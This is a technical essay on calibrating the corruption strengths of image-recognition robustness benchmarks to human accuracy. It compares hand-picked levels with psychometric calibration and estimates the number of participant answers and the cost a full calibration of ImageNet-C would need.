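The choice of levels can change which classifier does better. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better over Shen and colleagues' full range. In another pair, SIN did better than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but worse over the full range. Shen and colleagues attribute both results to the mild noise that ImageNet-C lacks.

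An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose two classifiers have the same chance rate and lapse rate as the invented observer. Classifier A stays accurate under mild noise and then fails abruptly (α = 0.30, β = 4), while classifier B loses accuracy gradually (α = 0.38, β = 1.5). The human thresholds in the second row, 0.136, 0.242 and 0.387, are the noise strengths at which the invented observer is 90%, 75% and 50% correct.

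| Noise levels in the test | Average accuracy of A | Average accuracy of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C's five levels | 70% | 69% |
| Three human thresholds | 58% | 60% |

Three of ImageNet-C's five levels are below the observer's 75% threshold, which favours A, while levels based on human thresholds give more weight to strong noise, which favours B. Neither ranking is the correct one. Calibration measures how hard each level is for people, but the benchmark maker still has to decide how much each level should count.

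The largest published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the levels. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66 between 40 models' results on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, so about 17% of model pairs were in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. But LAION-C differs from ImageNet-C in its distortions as well as its levels, and new distortions would probably reorder models even if difficulty were perfectly matched.

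The reversal that Xu and colleagues report is better evidence that difficulty matters, because they compared models within groups of pictures that people found similarly hard. They measured how closely models' errors resembled people's, not accuracy, by checking how often both failed on the same pictures and how often they then gave the same wrong answer. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks (the older type, including AlexNet and ResNet) made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On the next harder group, the transformers' errors were more human-like. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this order, but the abstract and results both support the order given here.) Models trained on both images and text did well in both groups. Averaging over all corruption strengths, as earlier studies often did, could hide such a reversal.

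### Image similarity as a cheaper anchor

Some benchmark makers replace human answers with formulas that compare the damaged picture with the original, which take very little compute. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) had good reason to do this in *RobustSpring*, because their benchmark tests programs that estimate depth and the motion of every pixel in a video, and people can't report either precisely enough for their accuracy to be useful. Testing one model on all 20 corruptions produces up to 2.1 terabytes of raw data, so they allowed only one level per corruption.

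To make the corruptions comparable, they adjusted each one until its structural similarity to the original (SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures) was about 0.7. For the four kinds of noise, they aimed for 0.2 instead, because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur. Gaussian noise meets this target at a standard deviation of 0.115, just below ImageNet-C's level 2.

These targets were checked with people in 14 sessions of ten comparisons each. In each comparison, participants saw a clean video frame beside three corrupted versions, with similarities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that looked "reasonably" corrupted. They chose the benchmark's level 87% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

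This supports the separate target for noise, but the test is coarse because the three versions were so far apart that participants might have been just as happy with a similarity of 0.5 as with 0.7. The study covered five of the 20 corruptions, and participants judged which damage looked plausible, not which made a task harder. Nobody compared blur directly with noise.

Different formulas can also rank the damage in two pictures differently. Becker and colleagues applied three formulas to ImageNet-C. The strongest JPEG compression does less damage than the weakest Gaussian noise by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares pixel values. It falls between noise levels 2 and 3 by structural similarity, and is almost identical to level 2 by LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network. A benchmark maker who matched JPEG compression to noise would get a different setting from each formula.

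The measured damage sometimes falls from one level to the next. Glass blur has a higher PSNR at level 4 than at level 3, and a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. For elastic distortion, PSNR rises from 12.8 decibels at level 2 to 18.7 at level 3. The second case is harder to interpret because elastic distortion moves pixels, and even a small shift can lower PSNR sharply.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* shows that a PSNR target can't guarantee equal difficulty. On ImageNet at level 5, patch masking, which hides a block of the picture, does more pixel damage than Gaussian noise, with a PSNR of 11.8 decibels against 13.4. Yet the three tested classifiers were right on 47 to 54% of the masked photographs and only 5 to 9% of the noisy ones. Structural similarity matches the classifiers' order in this case, at 0.67 for masking and 0.17 for noise. These results are for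 models, and people might find the two corruptions closer in difficulty.

### Suites released in 2026

Most new suites still use hand-picked levels, although some makers now check them more carefully. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests programs that look for missing people in drone photographs. It has three levels for each of nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and darkness. For each condition, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose a quantity that must rise or fall steadily from level to level. Eight conditions passed an automatic check on 20 images. Rain had no suitable image measure, so they increased the rain settings and inspected the results by eye.

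They explicitly don't treat these quantities as measures of difficulty, and their results support that choice. At level 3, smoke and dust reduce contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), but in one set of photographs the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a suite for programs that count people in crowds, has 23 corruptions at light, moderate and high levels. The average loss grew with the level for all 23. For blur in the distant part of the scene, it rose from 18% at the light level to 182% at the high one, but for several other corruptions it changed much less. The suite's high Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is weaker than ImageNet-C's level 1 if both use the same pixel scale.

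*DistortBench* (2026) ties its levels to human perception, but not to recognition. It asks models to identify the distortion in a picture, and its five levels run from barely perceptible to clearly visible. Its 25 distortion types and their settings come from KADID-10k, an older collection for research on image quality. People may still be able to name the object when a distortion is clearly visible. In line with this, Becker and colleagues found that distortions derived from KADID-10k generally hurt an object detector less than ImageNet-C's corruptions did at the same level number.

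*SwordBench* left out ImageNet-C's level 5 because of how the pictures looked, and chose from the rest partly by using the results of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It ran its detailed tests on Gaussian and shot noise because CLIP's accuracy dropped consistently at level 4. This is a practical way to find a level that affects models, but it doesn't measure how hard that level is for people.

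### The case for hand-picked levels

The main argument for keeping hand-picked levels is that they make results comparable across years. Researchers can test a 2026 classifier on the same ImageNet-C images as a 2019 one, and Becker and colleagues keep each suite's original levels for this reason. This is a reason not to change the images, but it doesn't rule out human calibration. A calibrated benchmark would be just as stable once its files were published. Researchers could also leave ImageNet-C unchanged, measure people's accuracy on it and report that accuracy beside each level, which would keep old results valid and make them easier to interpret.

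Level numbers aren't comparable unless the code is the same. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the levels didn't match in appearance or measured damage. More generally, they found that a level 3 could be barely measurable in one program and severe in another.

The meaning of an ImageNet-C score has also changed since 2019, although the images are the same. Noise and blur were unfamiliar to classifiers trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on web images have already been exposed to both, so a high score may reflect that exposure rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar corruptions. Calibrating corruption strength to human accuracy wouldn't fix this, because noise at a human threshold is no less familiar to such a model than noise at level 3.

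A stronger argument for hand-picked levels is that they can correspond to physical settings. In *AegisBench*, the three levels of darkness correspond to exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. None of the three detectors found anyone at the darkest level. A rescue team can compare these values with its own camera settings, whereas "the darkness at which people name 75% of objects" would be of little help in planning a flight. A benchmark meant to predict how a system will perform at dusk should use the light levels that occur at dusk.

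But hand-picked levels often fall short of this ideal. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose theirs to run from mild to severe and didn't fit them to real incidents. They also scaled motion blur to the size of the frame, so the blur at level 3 is 100 pixels long in one set of photographs and 16 in the other, even though most people in both sets fall in the same size range in pixels. ImageNet-C's snow has seven parameters and no obvious physical unit. Where a unit does exist, human calibration keeps it, so the invented observer's 75% threshold is still a noise standard deviation of 0.242.

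The last argument for hand-picked levels is that they require no human data, which may be reason enough to use them for a small suite. Shen and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the human testing needed to set levels by accuracy. People's accuracy fell in much the same way for four kinds of noise, and also for five kinds of blur, so one set of human answers might serve a whole family. To find such families, they showed people corrupted pictures and asked whether the same corruption had produced them. They estimate that this takes about five minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for a full experiment.

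The shortcut is promising but needs a firmer test. Shen and colleagues treated two curves as the same when their 83% confidence intervals overlapped, but intervals also overlap when there are too few data to detect a difference. The curves describe accuracy against visual change, so a benchmark maker would still need to convert visual change into settings for each program. The human data also can't replace model data, because most networks handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise when the damage was severe, while people did about equally well with both.

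### Models that outperform people

An image that nobody recognises may still contain enough information to identify the object. If so, a benchmark that stops increasing corruption when human accuracy falls to chance excludes usable images. It may also become too easy for the best models, since several already beat the best human observer by a wide margin on half of LAION-C's distortions.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the distorted images retained by further training a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 photographs with LAION-C's distortions. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 90% on the hardest vertical lines and from 15% to 48% on the hardest mosaics. The network therefore scored low before this training because it had not learned to use the information still in the pictures.

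The best human observer did better on the vertical lines than any of the models without this extra training, so the lines aren't an example of people at chance. But the same reasoning applies to people. If an observer does no better than guessing, that observer can't recover the label, but the image may still contain it.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that a label is unrecoverable, even when the network has been trained on the corruptions. The trained network's accuracy on the hardest stickers was only 14%, where chance is 6%, but a better network might do better. The sticker results are also less reliable than the others. Before the extra training, the accuracies for the five sticker levels average 45%, but the paper's summary table gives 25%. The two figures are 12% and 64% for geometric shapes, and they agree for vertical lines.

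The comparison also gives the network a large advantage in training. The students practised on 90 pictures without the distortions used in the main test, while the network trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with them. People can also learn to read unusual images, as radiologists do, but nobody has measured how well they would name objects behind vertical lines after weeks of practice. A human threshold therefore describes people with a certain amount of experience, which a benchmark should state.

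Models may also reach high accuracy on such pictures without recognising the object. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think models succeed at this level partly by using the background still visible, like the pond colours in the first section's frog example.

Benchmark makers can still include corruption levels beyond the human limit and report them separately, with people's accuracy beside each one. A classifier that correctly names 30% of the pictures beyond that limit has an ability that the tested people lack.

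## A calibration procedure for a whole benchmark and its cost

The procedure proposed here combines the methods from the earlier sections to calibrate all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Nobody has yet run it as a whole. It needs about 96,000 answers from 160 people, which would cost a few thousand euros or dollars in pay and fees.

### From the task to the finished levels

1. Choose the task and the criteria. People see each photograph for 2.5 seconds and have 2 more seconds to pick one of 16 names, as in LAION-C. The three levels of each corruption are the strengths at which people's average accuracy is 90%, 75% and 50%.
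2. Give every corruption a single strength scale. For snow, this means choosing a path through its seven settings.
3. Run short adaptive pilots. Five people each name 40 photographs per corruption, 600 in all, while psi-marginal or QUEST picks the strengths.
4. Fix five strengths per corruption from the pilot results, add clean photographs, and collect answers from 125 new people. Nobody sees the same photograph twice.
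5. Fit a hierarchical model that includes differences between people and between photographs.
6. Read the three levels off the fitted curves.
7. Check the levels on 30 new people and new photographs, and publish the measured accuracies with the benchmark.

Before paying participants, the benchmark maker can check the strength scales with image-similarity formulas. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* did this for its own corruptions and required the measured damage to increase with each level. This check would at least catch a snow corruption that gets milder halfway up its scale.

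The check in step 7 gives 400 answers for each of the 45 levels. With 30 people whose thresholds differ as much as in the invented population, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points at the 90% level, 3 at 75% and 4 at 50%. The same 30 people judge every level, so an unusually sharp-eyed group would make all the levels look too easy. If a level misses its target, the benchmark maker should report the accuracy people reached. Adjusting the level until it passes would turn the check into more calibration data, so the new level would need its own check.

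A fourth level, for example at 25% correct, would need no more answers in the main experiment because it comes from the same curve. It would need more answers only in the check.

### Why the adaptive stage comes first

Fixed strengths work well only if they cover the range in which accuracy falls. Suppose the experimenter divides the answers equally among noise strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which suit the invented observer. Halving all the strengths would put the 50% threshold beyond the strongest noise, and estimating it as precisely would take more than eight times as many answers. Doubling the original strengths instead would mean that the 75% threshold took 1.8 times as many answers to estimate as precisely.

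Adaptive procedures avoid most of this waste because they search for the range themselves. In the simulations by Chopin and colleagues, psi-marginal was 11 times as accurate as constant stimuli after 60 trials and 2.5 times as consistent when repeated. The constant stimuli in those simulations had to cover a very wide range of strengths, as they would for someone who has never tested people on fog.

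Once the range is known, fixed strengths let the experimenter prepare and save the images in advance, exactly as for the benchmark, and test hundreds of people at the same time. The strengths don't depend on an assumed slope, and other researchers can fit a different curve to the same data later.

### Three levels beside ImageNet-C's five

For the invented observer, the procedure should give noise levels close to 0.136, 0.242 and 0.387. The table places them among ImageNet-C's own.

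| Noise strength | Level | Invented observer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | ImageNet-C 1 | 95% |
| 0.12 | ImageNet-C 2 | 92% |
| 0.136 | Calibrated | 90% |
| 0.18 | ImageNet-C 3 | 84% |
| 0.242 | Calibrated | 75% |
| 0.26 | ImageNet-C 4 | 72% |
| 0.38 | ImageNet-C 5 | 51% |
| 0.387 | Calibrated | 50% |

Calibration would change little here. Each new level is within about 12% of a hand-picked one, and the gap between 0.38 and 0.387 is smaller than the likely measurement error. The clearest flaw in the hand-picked series is that levels 1 and 2 are almost equally easy. Because the observer is invented, this example doesn't show that ImageNet-C's noise levels suit real people. The main benefit of calibration may instead be making the middle level of fog as hard as the middle level of noise.

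### How many answers a threshold takes

If the slope is known and all N answers come from a strength with accuracy p, the log threshold has a standard error of k/√N, where k is the square root of the sweat factor from the section on QUEST. In natural logarithms,

k = √(p(1 − p)) / (β(p − γ)L)

with L = ln((1 − γ − λ)/(p − γ)) as before. At 75% correct, the invented observer has L = 0.2886, so k = 0.433/(2 × 0.6875 × 0.2886) = 1.09. An error of 0.05 in the logarithm is about 5% of the strength, so the experimenter needs (1.09/0.05)², or roughly 480 answers.

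| Accuracy | k | Answers for a 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.96 | 1,540 |
| 75% | 1.09 | 480 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 240 |

Together that is about 2,260 answers per corruption and 34,000 for all 15, or 42 hours at 4.5 seconds each.

This is a best case. In *Determining thresholds using adaptive procedures and psychometric fits*, Karmali, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2015) derive the same kind of limit from Fisher information, which measures how much a set of answers reveals about a parameter. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be lower than the inverse of the Fisher information. They compared adaptive procedures with this limit by simulating people who judged whether they had moved left or right. The best three procedures reached 41 to 58% of the ideal efficiency after 50 trials and up to 84% after 200.

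Their task differs from naming photographs, and their "threshold" is the spread of the curve, so the percentages are only a rough guide. At 50% efficiency, a 40-trial pilot run would be as informative as 20 ideal trials and would give one person's 75% threshold with an error of about 24%. Averaging the thresholds of five people leaves an error of about 16%, including the differences between them, which is accurate enough to choose the fixed strengths but not to set the levels.

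### Unknown slopes and different people

The figure of 34,000 answers depends on the assumption that the slope is known. If it were, one threshold would give the other two, and measuring all three would be unnecessary. In a real experiment, the slope and the lapse rate are both unknown, so the experimenter has to fit a whole curve.

With equal numbers of answers at the six strengths from 0 to 0.6, k rises to 2.92 for the 90% threshold, 1.62 for 75% and 1.06 for 50%, but every answer now helps to estimate all three thresholds. About 3,400 answers per corruption reduce the error to 5% at the 90% threshold, 2.8% at 75% and 1.8% at 50%. For 15 corruptions, this comes to 51,000 answers, or 64 hours.

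The number of answers needed also depends on the slope, since k is inversely proportional to β. A corruption with β = 1.5 needs 1.8 times as many answers as one with β = 2, while a steep one with β = 4 needs only a quarter as many. The experimenter could therefore check the slopes partway through and move answers from the steep corruptions to the shallow ones.

Differences between photographs add no further error, because the invented observer's curve already describes one person naming many different photographs. But thresholds also differ between people, and if their spread is 0.12 log units, testing 30 people leaves an error of 5% even if each names an unlimited number of photographs. With 100 people and 5,000 answers per corruption, the combined error from the two sources is 5% at the 90% threshold.

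The 125 people in step 4 meet this requirement if each names 600 photographs, 50 for each of 12 corruptions. Every corruption then gets 5,000 answers from 100 people. This balance depends on an invented spread, so the experimenter should revisit it once real data are available. *Power Contours* shows one way to do this, by drawing smaller samples from a finished experiment on visual thresholds to see how the statistical power changes.

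| Stage | People | Answers | Trial time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots | 5 | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| Main experiment | 125 | 75,000 | 94 hours |
| Check | 30 | 18,000 | 22 hours |
| Total | 160 | 96,000 | 120 hours |

The total is almost three times the original 42 hours and about eight times the size of LAION-C's human experiment. It is feasible, since Shen and colleagues ran a larger experiment that collected about 120,000 answers.

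### Practice, rejected data and pay

People also need time to learn the task, and Li and colleagues gave their students ten minutes of practice. With the same practice, 45 minutes of trials, and five minutes for instructions and breaks, a session lasts one hour. Li and colleagues also excluded one of their 20 participants, who reported extreme tiredness. At the same rate, the benchmark maker would have to invite about 170 people to keep 160.

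At LAION-C's base pay of 12 euros an hour, 170 laboratory sessions would cost 2,040 euros. That rate is now below the minimum wage in Germany, where the experiment took place. The minimum is 13.90 euros in 2026 and will be 14.60 from January 2027 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Fünfte Verordnung zur Anpassung der Höhe des Mindestlohns*, 2025). Paid observers aren't necessarily employees, but Li and colleagues used the minimum wage as their standard, and bonuses brought the final pay above it. At the 2026 rate, the sessions would cost about 2,360 euros.

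Online experiments add a platform fee. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of one third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies, plus tax on the fee in some countries.

An hour is long for an online study. Prolific cites research suggesting that pay below about $12.50 an hour for 15-minute studies, or $16 an hour for half-hour ones, attracts a narrower range of people. Prolific earns a percentage of what participants receive, so it benefits from higher rates, but a benchmark meant to represent people in general shouldn't draw only on those who accept the lowest pay.

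Half-hour sessions could hold 300 photographs and a shorter practice, so the 96,000 answers would take 320 sessions. Online data are more likely to be unusable. In the image-compression study by Lin and colleagues, about a quarter of the workers failed the entry quiz. If the experimenter pays for 400 sessions and discards 80, the total is 200 paid hours.

| Setting | Hourly pay | Total with fees |
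| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, LAION-C's rate | €12.00 | €2,040 |
| Laboratory, German minimum wage in 2026 | €13.90 | €2,360 |
| Prolific, university | $16.00 | $4,270 |
| Prolific, company | $16.00 | $4,570 |

Connect, a competing platform, would be slightly cheaper. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists fees of 25% for academic research and 40% for other customers, for totals of $4,000 and $4,480 respectively.

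Shorter trials would save more than a cheaper platform. Shen and colleagues estimate 5.55 hours for 10,000 answers, or 2 seconds each, because their participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. At that pace, the trial time would fall from 120 hours to 53. But the thresholds would reflect what people recognise at a glance, and most would probably be lower.

### Costs outside the trials

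If one experimenter runs five laboratory sessions a day in a single testing room, 170 sessions take 34 working days, and the experimenter's wages would probably exceed the observers'. Equipment adds to the cost. Li and colleagues used a darkened cabin, a special monitor and a chin rest that kept the viewing distance at 65 centimetres. Online studies avoid these costs but give up control over the screen and viewing distance.

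Either kind of study needs ethics board approval, informed consent and secure storage of personal data. These requirements cost little but can delay a project, and few makers of corruption benchmarks have met them before.

Preparing the 16 answer categories also takes work. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 16 and removed by hand any photographs that showed objects from two groups or required specific cultural knowledge. They ended up with 273 photographs per group, 4,368 in all. Half of these would be enough for the pilots and the main experiment, leaving the other half for the check.

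With this simplification, people would never see the other 715 ImageNet categories, although the benchmark would apply the same corruption levels to them. The experiment also wouldn't measure how much noise people tolerate when telling one breed of dog from another.

### Asking for the right precision

The simplest way to reduce the number of answers needed is to state the required precision in accuracy instead of strength. A 5% error in strength changes the invented observer's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points at the 50% threshold but by only 0.8 at the 90% threshold. The 90% threshold therefore takes the most answers to measure to a given precision in strength, even though errors there matter least to a benchmark defined by human accuracy.

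The next table compares the full plan with one that has only 50 people in the main experiment. It gives the standard error of each level in percentage points of accuracy.

| Level | 125 people, 75,000 answers | 50 people, 30,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The smaller plan would cut the total cost almost in half and seems good enough for most benchmarks. An error of two or three percentage points is small compared with the mismatches in LAION-C, where people's average accuracy ranged from 29% to 71% across distortions.

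In the full plan, 12,500 of the main answers are for clean photographs, so that each corruption has its own estimate of the lapse rate. If the lapse rate is the same for all 15 corruptions, about 1,000 answers for clean photographs would be enough for the whole benchmark, with almost no loss of precision.

Fitting curves to the answers that Geirhos and colleagues collected, and that Xu and colleagues have reused, would give the pilots starting values for the slopes of noise and blur, but not for the noise strengths.

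### One curve for several corruptions

Shen and colleagues suggest reusing one human curve for a whole family of corruptions. On ImageNet-C, this would only reduce the number of curves from 15 to 12, saving 15,000 answers in the full plan, or 19 hours. The three noise types could share one curve, and defocus and glass blur could share another. Motion blur and zoom blur would still need their own, because motion blur had a different curve and they didn't test zoom blur.

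To transfer a curve, the benchmark maker would measure the visual change that Gaussian noise causes at its 75% threshold, then find the shot noise setting that causes the same change on average. This step requires no human participants, but the match has to be very close. With uniform noise, people's accuracy hardly falls until the visual change reaches 0.8. If accuracy then drops to chance between 0.8 and 1, a mismatch of 0.02 in that range shifts it by about nine percentage points.

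Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two curves agree this closely. The five-minute test for finding new families has the same weakness, since almost any pair of corruptions would pass with few answers. Shen and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on who takes part, and that the test misses corruptions that look different but are equally harmful. Wrongly accepting a pair is worse than missing one, because it produces a wrong level rather than only an unnecessary experiment.

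The check in step 7 makes the shortcut much safer. If the benchmark maker uses the Gaussian curve to set shot noise levels, testing those levels on new people would usually reveal a nine-point mismatch at the 75% level, because the standard error there is about three points. Borrowing a curve within the noise family is therefore reasonable only if the levels are checked afterwards.

### Predicting thresholds with a network

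A more ambitious way to reduce the cost of calibration is to train a neural network to predict human thresholds. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) did this for changes in the brightness of one object in a photograph, such as a pasted-in person whose lighting doesn't match the scene.

They first measured detection thresholds in a laboratory. Each of 120 observers saw an original photograph beside an altered copy, with the altered object marked, and had to pick the original. QUEST chose the size of the change over about 20 trials per photograph. After removing outliers, the researchers had two average thresholds for each of 295 photographs, one for darkening and one for brightening. On average, people noticed a change of about 0.24 stops, which makes an object roughly 17% brighter or darker.

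The network first learned to predict how much the brightness of each pixel had changed, using a large collection of photographs without any human answers. It then learned from the human thresholds to label each pixel as visibly too dark, visibly too bright or neither. When the researchers froze most of what the network had learned in the first stage, its error on photographs it hadn't seen was 0.1148, compared with 3.97 when they let the second stage change everything.

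Dolhasz and colleagues describe the figure of 0.1148 inconsistently. In the abstract, it is an average error in stops, which would be about half the typical threshold. In the results table, it is a mean squared error, which would make the typical error its square root, 0.34 stops, and that is larger than the thresholds themselves. Their description of the method supports the second reading. They had no earlier method to compare with, so it's unclear whether the network does better than predicting the average threshold for every photograph.

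Dolhasz and colleagues say the method could extend to blur and colour shifts. But it predicts when people notice a change to one part of a picture, not when they can no longer name the object. A benchmark maker would have to collect naming thresholds to train such a network and more to test it. The brightness study used 41,725 answers for a single kind of change, more than eight times the 5,000 per corruption in the full plan. A network might eventually be worthwhile if it could predict thresholds for corruptions it had never seen, but for setting three levels of a known corruption, asking people directly takes fewer answers.
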